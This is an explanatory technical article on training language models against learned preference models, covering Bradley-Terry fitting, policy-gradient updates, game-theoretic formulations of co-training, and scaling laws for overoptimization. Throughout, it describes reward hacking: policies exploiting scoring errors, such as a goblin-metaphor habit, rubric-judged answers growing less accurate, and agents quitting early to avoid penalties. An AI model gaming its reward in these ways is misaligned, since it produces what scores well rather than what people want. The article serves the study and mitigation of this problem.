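# Training against a learned preference model: the min-max game, the irregular reward landscape, and how gradient descent can be misled

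## Preference models, policies and how one trains the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward qualities that people recognise in an answer but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact. It uses two neural networks. The preference model, which many papers call a reward model, learns from human comparisons of answers to give any answer a numerical score. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training shifts that distribution toward answers with high scores. The method became prominent in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and developers still use it in 2026, usually alongside other sources of reward.

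Training maximises a score, called the proxy reward whatever its source, as a stand-in for the true reward, which is what people want from an answer. An exploit is an answer, or a kind of answer, with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and producing exploits is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case. A reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, so the models produced them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data for creature-words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins became more frequent again in that model.

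### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, and developers then fine-tune it on answers that people have written. Good written answers are expensive, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers next collect comparisons (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, but the label does not record whether the reason was the name, the caveat or the length. A preference model trained on such labels can learn to favor any of these.

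To build the preference model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a layer that produces a single number, r. They then need a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert derives this formula from an older version, in which each item has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Setting p = e^r, where r is the score, lets the network output any number, positive or negative, and makes the probability a sigmoid of the difference in scores.

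Fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer leads by one point the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the loss is 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order affect the parameters most. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change. Calculating it over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch, called a minibatch, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats with another. Each estimate is noisy but right on average. Lambert adds that developers typically go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

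Because the formula contains only the difference between two scores, adding the same constant to both doesn't change the result. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. This matters when reading training curves, especially when comparing curves from two different preference models.

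A preference model's scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers fit. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, points out that human preferences can be intransitive on complex questions, depend on framing, and drift during and after labelling. He calls a learned reward a "moving, noisy proxy". The comparisons also constrain scores only for answers like those that annotators saw. On other kinds of answer the preference model extrapolates, and the fitting procedure does not check the result.

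### What the policy maximises

The simplest objective would be the expected proxy reward, meaning the average score of the policy's answers over many prompts. Liu and colleagues warn that maximising this alone can make training unstable, and can carry the policy far from where it started, into the preference model's weaknesses. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

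Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and π₀ is a reference policy, normally the model after fine-tuning on written answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π₀. A larger coefficient β penalizes divergence from π₀ more heavily.

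How much protection the penalty gives depends heavily on β. For a fixed preference model, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference policy would produce an exploit once in a million answers, and the preference model scores it two points above everything else. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e², about 7.4, so it stays very rare. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the optimal policy produces the exploit more than 99% of the time. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so this is a limit rather than a forecast. Still, the penalty discourages answers that are rare under the reference policy whether or not they are good, and a large enough error in the score will outweigh it.

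### The update, and why samples are enough

Text is discrete. Nobody can make a word slightly different and see whether the score goes up, as one could with the brightness of a pixel. The policy-gradient method gets round this by working on probabilities. The policy writes several answers, the preference model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. In symbols,

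gradient of E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of answer y. The identity follows from the fact that ∇π = π ∇ log π, which turns a sum over all possible answers into an average over the policy's own answers, and sampling can estimate an average. The score enters only as a multiplier, so the update never needs the derivative of the preference model or any look inside it. A test program or another language model acting as judge can supply the number equally well. Developers apply the update to minibatches of prompts, which makes it SGD run uphill.

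A popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives a form in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the multiplier for each is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get multipliers of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry leaves in each prompt's scores. But because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 get practically the same multipliers, so a difference that may be only error can cause as large a step as a real one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, limits how far the probabilities can usefully move from the previous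 policy in one update.

Each update uses only answers the policy has sampled. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per sample will probably not appear in a run of a hundred thousand samples, and until it does, the preference model's error on it has no effect on training. Once the exploit appears and scores highly, the next update makes it more likely, so it appears more often in later samples, and each appearance reinforces it further. Which errors matter therefore depends on the path the policy takes across the reward landscape, which is the expected proxy reward as a function of the policy's parameters.

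### Frozen, retrained in rounds, or co-trained

In classical reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the designer of the algorithm takes it as given. Lambert observes that in RLHF the preference model takes the environment's place, and that developers can keep this model fixed or change it during training.

In the standard pipeline, developers fit the preference model, freeze it and train the policy against it to the end. This keeps the reward landscape fixed, which makes optimisation easier, but the policy can exploit any error in the model for the whole run. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies against a frozen learned scorer. When the scorer gave a continuous reward, every run declined late in training. The policy exploited whatever bias remained in the score, so answers drifted longer or shorter depending on how strongly the researchers had corrected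 for length. Reducing the score to two values kept training stable, but those runs peaked lower than the ones with a continuous score.

The obvious repair is to retrain the preference model in rounds. Developers pause training, sample answers from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the preference model on the new labels and resume. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list this as an advantage of the method because the reward can adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. The new labels cover the answers the policy now gives, including any that exploit the preference model. Between rounds, though, the preference model is frozen again, and each round is expensive. Lambert puts a typical human-data contract at about $500,000, with much of the early batches thrown away.

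Continuous co-training updates both models in the same run without pauses, each in response to the other's latest behaviour, so the reward landscape changes while the policy is being optimised against it. People cannot label answers at that pace, so most of the feedback has to come from models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model of that name, describes an extreme form in which the policy network is also the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. According to the report, this arrangement produces highly robust scoring from a minimal set of human annotations. However, any step that changes how the network writes can also change how it grades, and a blind spot in one role may well be a blind spot in the other.

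### Preference models among other rewards in 2026

Preference models are no longer the only source of reward. When a program can check the outcome, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, developers mostly reward the checked result. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), such checks are reliable but need a checkable outcome, while preference models apply broadly but need preference labels and can be opaque. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model from the Chinese company StepFun that was trained with both, using task-specific checkers for one group of prompts and a preference model for the rest.

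That preference model is generative, meaning that it is a language model that reasons in words before giving a verdict. StepFun trained it on comparisons with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) likewise keeps an RLHF stage, in which a generative preference model of 235 billion parameters compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. Whether generative models are better than scalar models, which output only a number, seems to depend on size. NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative models generalise better, and expects less reward hacking as a result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but barely improved up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *DeepSeek-V4*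 drops scalar models altogether.

In their place, *DeepSeek-V4* uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that an AI judge marks as met or unmet for each answer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) had already combined checkable rewards with a rubric that the model applied to its own outputs. Rubrics are easier to interpret than a single learned number, but they depend strongly on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. With a weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the score from a panel of three stronger judges had levelled off. A much stronger judge narrowed the gap, but even then, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges working without it preferred the model from before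 training. The trained answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Rule-based rewards are proxies too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards, with no learned scorer involved. Little is known about how the largest closed developers mix these signals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) says only that the model underwent "substantial post-training" toward the values in its constitution.

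The policy-gradient update treats the score as correct, whatever its source. The usual intuitions about SGD come from problems in which the objective is fixed and any errors in it do not depend on where the optimiser goes. Here the policy generates the answers that are scored, so training can lead it to answers whose scores are wrong. Developers who find such an exploit may lower its score, and training then moves the policy toward other answers, which begins to resemble a two-player game. How does gradient-based training behave under these conditions?

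## When training against a preference model is a min-max game

How gradient-based training behaves depends first on whether the set-up is a game, and if so, which kind. A min-max game has two players and a single quantity, which one player raises and the other lowers. Whether a set-up fits this description depends on what each network's updates optimise. If only one network changes during training, there is no game. If both change, and each objective depends on the other network's parameters, there is a game. It is zero-sum, which for two players means the same as min-max, if one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the players can also gain together, it is general-sum.

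Two players' objectives still make a min-max game if they differ only in terms that the other player alone controls, because those terms change a player's payoff but not its best response.

### Frozen and retrained preference models

When the preference model is frozen, the policy is the only player. The policy can exploit the preference model's flaws, but the preference model doesn't change in response. Training is therefore ordinary optimisation of a flawed objective, and problems specific to games, such as two learners cycling as each adapts to the other, cannot arise.

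Retraining in rounds adds a second player. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the two objectives as follows:

Policy: maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Preference model: minimise E_π[prediction error of r on (x, y)] + regularisation

Both averages run over answers that the policy writes, so each player's result depends on the other's choice. But the preference model minimises its prediction error, not the policy's score. Suppose the error is ½(r − u)², where r is the score and u is the true reward. Its derivative with respect to r is r − u, so retraining lowers the score of an answer that scores 5 and is worth 2, and the policy loses. Retraining raises the score of an answer that scores 2 and is worth 5, and both players gain. In a min-max game, the preference model would lower the score in both cases.

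Comparisons work the same way. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted probability that people prefer the policy's answer, minus the actual probability. If the preference model predicts 73%, retraining narrows the gap when people choose the answer 50% of the time and widens it when they choose it 90% of the time.

Retraining the preference model resembles a min-max game because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, and overrated answers are over-represented among those. When a policy exploits the preference model, most corrections therefore lower the policy's scores. But retraining need not lower scores that are already correct. A rise in the policy's score after retraining does not indicate a fault, since the old preference model may have underrated good answers.

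The same structure appears in robotics, with a learned simulator in place of the preference model. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it a two-player general-sum game. They point out that in general games no single function measures progress toward an equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing alone. Even at an equilibrium, the policy may fall short of optimal. Their bound on this shortfall includes a term for how differently the real world and the simulator respond to an optimal policy, and the current policy may never produce the behaviour that would reveal this difference. Similarly, in RLHF, the preference model can be accurate on everything the policy now writes, and the policy can be optimal against that model, while better answers go unsampled because the model underrates them.

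Developers often retrain the preference model almost to convergence between short stretches of policy training. Gauthier and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy, as leader, commits to a choice and the preference model, as follower, then plays its best response. Standard algorithms compute only the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the preference model fixed. The leader's full gradient also includes the effect of the policy's answers on the scores that the retrained preference model will give.

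With squared error, a rough version of the missing part adds −(r − u) · ‖∇r‖² to the reward for each answer, where ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on an answer moves its own score. A policy trained with this term would avoid overrated answers and seek out underrated ones. Without it, Gauthier and colleagues argue, the policy can exploit the preference model's errors and produce training data that reinforce them, which they call alignment collapse. In their tests with small networks, collapse was particularly likely when the preference model was too simple to represent the true reward. The correction depends on accurate labels, however, because it favours answers that will raise later scores. With biased annotators, it would favour answers that train the preference model to share their bias.

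Two networks can also share an objective instead of competing. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and the preference model, and treats both updates as steps toward the same unknown distribution of ideal answers. However, if both models overrate the same kind of answer, the updates may not correct the error.

### The pessimistic form

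Comparisons leave the scores of many answers undetermined. A pessimistic method assumes the worst about them: the policy maximises its score under whichever preference model scores it lowest while still fitting the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write this as

max over π, min over r of η · {E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)} + L(r)

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on a fixed set of comparisons. It acts as a penalty rather than a strict constraint, so the preference model may fit the comparisons slightly worse if that lowers the policy's score enough. η sets how much worse the fit can get for a given reduction in score. E_base[r] is the average score of a baseline, such as the answers that annotators chose. Without this term, subtracting a constant from every score would lower the policy's score without changing L(r), so the objective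 would have no minimum.

Both players optimize this same expression in opposite directions, so the game is exactly min-max. For a fixed r, the policy optimizes the usual RLHF objective, since L(r) and the baseline score do not depend on the policy. The only difference from ordinary training is that the preference model's loss now includes the policy's score.

An example in the paper has three possible answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single comparison, in which a beat b. Nothing in it constrains the score of c, so an ordinary preference model could rate c highly. A pessimistic one will rate c as low as it can, because doing so doesn't worsen its fit to the data. If the baseline is a, a policy that always answers a scores the same as the baseline under any preference model, while one that moves to b or c could score lower.

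Liu, Lu and colleagues then eliminate the game by algebra. They first swap the order, so that the preference model moves before the policy. For a given r, the best policy π_r is again proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), and its score minus the penalty comes to β log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The preference model is left to minimise

η · E_base[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] + L(r)

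The bracket is the lead that the best policy has over the baseline. Rearranging the formula for π_r gives r = β log(π_r / π₀) + β log Z. When this replaces r in the bracket, the Z terms cancel and leave −β log π_r(y|x), plus a term that training cannot change. The objective becomes

ηβ · E_base[−log π(y|x)] + L(β log(π / π₀))

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the baseline's answers. It appears because when a preference model keeps the best policy's lead small, that policy still produces baseline answers. The second term is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. In the three-answer example, DPO alone drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how the remaining probability is split between a and c, so its solutions include a policy that answers c half the time. With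 the imitation term, the policy always answers a.

In practice, this min-max problem becomes a single minimisation over one network, with no second learner to destabilise it. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), by contrast, keeps a separate preference model and makes it pessimistic. When algebra can't reduce the problem to a single minimisation, the inner minimum can also put kinks in the objective where the worst-case preference model changes abruptly.

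Liu, Lu and colleagues report better results than DPO with two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models. They also prove that the policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. However, the constant in front contains (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible score, and this factor is about 22,000 for R = 5. At 95% confidence, even with ideal coverage, the bound is too loose to be useful below roughly 20 million comparisons. The bound supports the method's general approach but cannot predict how well a real run will do. Pessimism also has a drawback, because the policy in the example would have avoided c even if c had been the best answer.

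### Minimising the largest error

The second exact form changes how developers choose the preference model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose

min over r, max over π of |E_π[u] − E_π[r]|

where u is again the true reward. Ordinary fitting minimises the average error over a dataset, and a small average can hide a large error on a rare answer. Here the opposing policy can put all its probability on that answer. For a single prompt and an unrestricted choice of policy, the inner maximum is simply the largest error on any answer.

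Dann and colleagues developed the method for simulators and tested it on control tasks, not language models. It reduced prediction error in the hardest regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 across five environments. In a pendulum task, error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The model had limited capacity, and the method used it where errors were most exploitable.

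They suggest that the loop of retraining in rounds is arguably an attempt to solve this formula. That seems too strong, because the adversary in the formula maximises the error, whereas the policy in the loop maximises the score. Suppose answer A is worth 9 and scores 9, B is worth 1 and scores 6, and C is worth 8 and scores 4. The policy in the loop writes A, which reveals no error, while the adversary writes B, where the error is 5. The preference model underrates C by 4, but the loop won't reveal this as long as A scores higher. Comparisons also cannot fix the constant in each prompt's scores. Adding 10 to every score would change the formula's value by 10 without changing the trained policy, so a version for preference models needs a baseline, like the one in the pessimistic form.

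Computing a reward model's error requires knowing the true reward, so a practical adversary needs a source of correct labels. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gets these labels by starting from correct reasoning. A generator alters a correct step to make it wrong, and a model that scores individual reasoning steps must detect the change. The generator and the scorer have opposed aims on these altered steps. The generator is the adversary, and it is a separate network from the policy that developers mean to deploy.

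### Worst cases within a fixed set

A third approach leaves the proxy reward as it is and limits how far the true reward can differ from it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. The policy maximises its expected reward under the worst of these:

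max over π, min over R in the set of E_π[R]

The inner minimum has an exact solution. With rewards rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the policy maximises

ρ · E_π[r] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ²(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[r]²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π₀)² over the reference policy's behaviour, minus one. As in the pessimistic form, the adversary disappears and leaves a penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour, but this penalty can be far harsher than the KL penalty. Suppose the earlier exploit, which the reference policy produces once in a million answers, now has a score two standard deviations above average. Moving all probability to it gives a KL divergence of 13.8, so with β = 0.1 the KL penalty is about 1.4, which is less than the gain of 2. In the worst-case objective with ρ = 0.9, the gain is 1.8 and the penalty is about 436.

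If the true reward belongs to the set, the objective is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference policy. However, an excellent answer that is equally rare gets the same penalty. Developers also have to supply ρ, which they could estimate by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers. In the published experiments, which cover five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method with a similar penalty.

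The adversary in a min-max objective may make no difference to the result. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to address noisy labels. The policy maximises a DPO-style objective based on margins, the gaps between its implied scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The adversary can move these margins by an average distance of up to ε. With no other restriction, a lemma in the paper shows that the worst case equals the ordinary objective minus ε. Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best, so training without an adversary has the same optimum. The practical algorithm also confines the margins to a window and approximates the loss with straight segments, so any benefit from the adversary must come from differences like these.

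### Discriminators

The oldest of these games comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became known for generating images. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator trains to fool the discriminator. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace how this idea passed into imitation learning through a method called GAIL, in which the discriminator separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives a simple version for language models:

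max over r, min over π of E_expert[r] − E_π[r]

The scorer widens the gap between the expert's scores and the policy's, and the policy narrows it by raising its own score. The expert's score does not depend on the policy, so the game is exactly zero-sum. The scoring function r needs some limit, since otherwise the scorer could widen any gap indefinitely by scaling up r. Sun and van der Schaar's general formula includes such a limit by passing the policy's scores through a convex function. Different functions make the policy minimise different measures of its distance from the expert, including two forms of KL divergence.

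A discriminator can look much like a preference model, especially when it trains on pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. The difference is how the winner of each pair is chosen. If the expert's answer wins automatically, lowering the policy's score always reduces the scorer's loss, even when the policy's answer is better. The game is then strictly zero-sum only if the policy trains on the same function of the scores. If people or a judge choose the winner, the policy's answer can win, and the game is general-sum. Self-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to match a set of expert answers, is of the first kind, according to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. The ideal outcome of such training is a policy that the scorer cannot distinguish from the expert. This suits developers who have excellent examples, but the objective doesn't reward improving on them.

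### Why the order of the players matters

In a min-max game, moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can respond to the first. Suppose two preference models fit the data equally well. One gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, and the other does the reverse. If the policy chooses a single answer first, the worst-case preference model gives that answer 0. If the preference model is fixed first, the policy chooses the answer with the higher score and gets 1.

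The difference disappears when both players can mix. A policy that writes A and B equally often gets ½ from either preference model. A preference model that averages the two gives both answers ½, so no policy can get more than ½ from it. The order of play then no longer affects the value, which lets Liu, Lu and colleagues swap the players in their derivation. They require the set of preference models to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded). They also require that, for any weighted average of two models in the set, some single model in the set does at least as well against every policy. Any mixture of two policies is also a policy, and the KL penalty makes the best response unique.

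If several policies are optimal against the averaged preference model, solving the swapped problem could give the right value but the wrong policy. Here every policy gets ½ against that model, including one that always writes A, whose worst case is 0. A KL penalty toward a reference policy that writes both answers equally often makes the even mixture the only optimal policy, and that mixture is the safe choice. The theorem's conditions concern preference models and policies as functions. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their outputs, so the theorem does not guarantee that gradient steps on the parameters will find the solution.

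The formula for the largest error depends on whether the preference model or the policy is chosen first. A preference model chosen first must be accurate for every policy. If the policy is chosen first, the preference model only has to match that policy's average true reward, so the gap between the two averages can be zero while large errors remain elsewhere. Retraining the preference model on the current policy's answers is closer to this second case.

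No such theorem holds for general-sum games, so changing the leader changes the problem. Rajeswaran and colleagues derive two families of algorithms, one for each choice of leader. In both, the follower has to learn quickly while the leader learns slowly. In RLHF, retraining the preference model thoroughly after each small policy update makes the policy the leader. Training the policy to convergence before each small change to the preference model makes the preference model the leader. Researchers have written the same method both ways. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, while *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) makes the preference model the leader by putting its loss at the upper level and the policy below it.

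### Two policies under one fixed preference

Nash learning from human feedback is also a min-max game, but a different one. Both players are policies, and a fixed rule gives the probability P that people prefer one answer to another. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, state it as

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

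where τ sets the strength of the penalties. One policy's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Its purpose is to handle cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can represent. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of annotators, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Without the KL penalties, the equilibrium is to write A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent.

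Pásztor and colleagues propose a sequential version, in which the second policy sees the first one's actual answer before replying. Randomising no longer helps the first policy, so it can settle on one answer. Here it would choose A, which wins 40% of the time against its strongest reply, C, while B and C win only 35% and 25% against theirs. The second policy learns to improve on a given answer, which is also useful after training.

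Neither version protects against an inaccurate preference rule. The rule stays fixed, so if it overrates confident errors, both policies can learn to make them.

### The set-ups compared

| Set-up | The policy's objective | The other player's objective | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | Maximise score minus KL penalty | None | No game |
| Retraining in rounds (Gauthier and colleagues) | Maximise score minus KL penalty | Preference model: minimise prediction error on the policy's answers | No |
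| Shared objective (*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*) | Approach the ideal distribution of answers | Preference model: score answers in line with the same distribution | No, cooperative |
| Pessimistic form (Liu, Lu and colleagues) | Maximise score relative to a baseline, minus KL penalty | Preference model: minimise the policy's relative score plus misfit to the comparisons | Yes |
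| Largest error (Dann and colleagues) | Maximise the gap between true and proxy reward | Preference model: minimise that gap | Yes, but not if the policy maximises its score instead |
| Correlated proxies (Liu, Sun and Zheng) | Maximise expected reward in the worst case | Adversary: choose the reward function that minimises it, within the set | Yes |
| Shifted margins (Chu and colleagues) | Maximise the worst-case fit to the recorded preferences | Adversary: shift the margins to minimise the fit, within a limit | Yes |
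| Discriminator (*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*) | Maximise its own score | Scorer: maximise the expert's score minus the policy's | Yes |
| Nash learning (Pásztor and colleagues) | Maximise win rate minus KL penalty | Rival policy: minimise the first policy's win rate, with its own KL penalty | Yes, with a fixed preference rule |

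## Measuring how easily a policy exploits a preference model

Whether developers freeze the preference model or retrain it in rounds, the policy has time to find errors before anyone corrects them. How much harm this does depends on how many bad answers score highly and how soon training reaches them. Researchers can search for such answers before training a policy against the preference model. They can also track a second, more trusted score during training and see where it stops rising.

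### A large model in place of people

Ideally people would supply the trusted score, but having them rate answers at every stage of many runs is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller preference models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised policies against them. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward, which they could measure for any answer at any point.

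The researchers optimised the proxy reward using reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and using best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score to zero at the start. The gold score then followed two curves:

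Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b how quickly they wear off. Both depend on the preference model and the optimisation method. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n (invented values), the slope of the gold score, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the score peaks at 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. Six samples give d ≈ 1 and a gold score of 0.75, so most of the benefit comes early. At d = 4 the gold score is back to zero, although the proxy reward has risen throughout.

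For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so its position is very sensitive to b. If a/b is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55, but if b is 9% lower, it comes at about 99. A developer would need to know b very precisely to choose a stopping point from the formula alone.

The paper also applies best-of-n to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored well. Results for a single question are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged across questions.

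Larger preference models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data had no effect on it. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

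The KL penalty gave no measurable protection beyond stopping the policy earlier, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the preference model in k rounds, but did not test the prediction. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add together, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

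Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extrapolation, because simple noise in the proxy reward would slow the gains without reversing them. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a preference model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise has a different effect. If the proxy reward is the sum of a normally distributed true reward and independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward selects partly for noise, but the true reward still rises with the proxy reward. When the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points better.

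### A larger gold model and more data

These curves date from the GPT-3 era, and Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, if true rewards are normally distributed, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

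where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence from the reference policy, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning starts from a fact about chance: the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nothing in the data distinguishes the others from average ones. The K in the formula plays the same role, since a KL divergence of K allows roughly a choice of the best among e^K draws.

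Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the preference model. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1000, the threshold is K ≈ 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons raise the threshold to 8.7 and the ceiling on the gain by about 17%. But nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for predicting the effect of more data than for setting a KL budget.

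To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each preference model grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. The exact form remains uncertain because log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest model, but the results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

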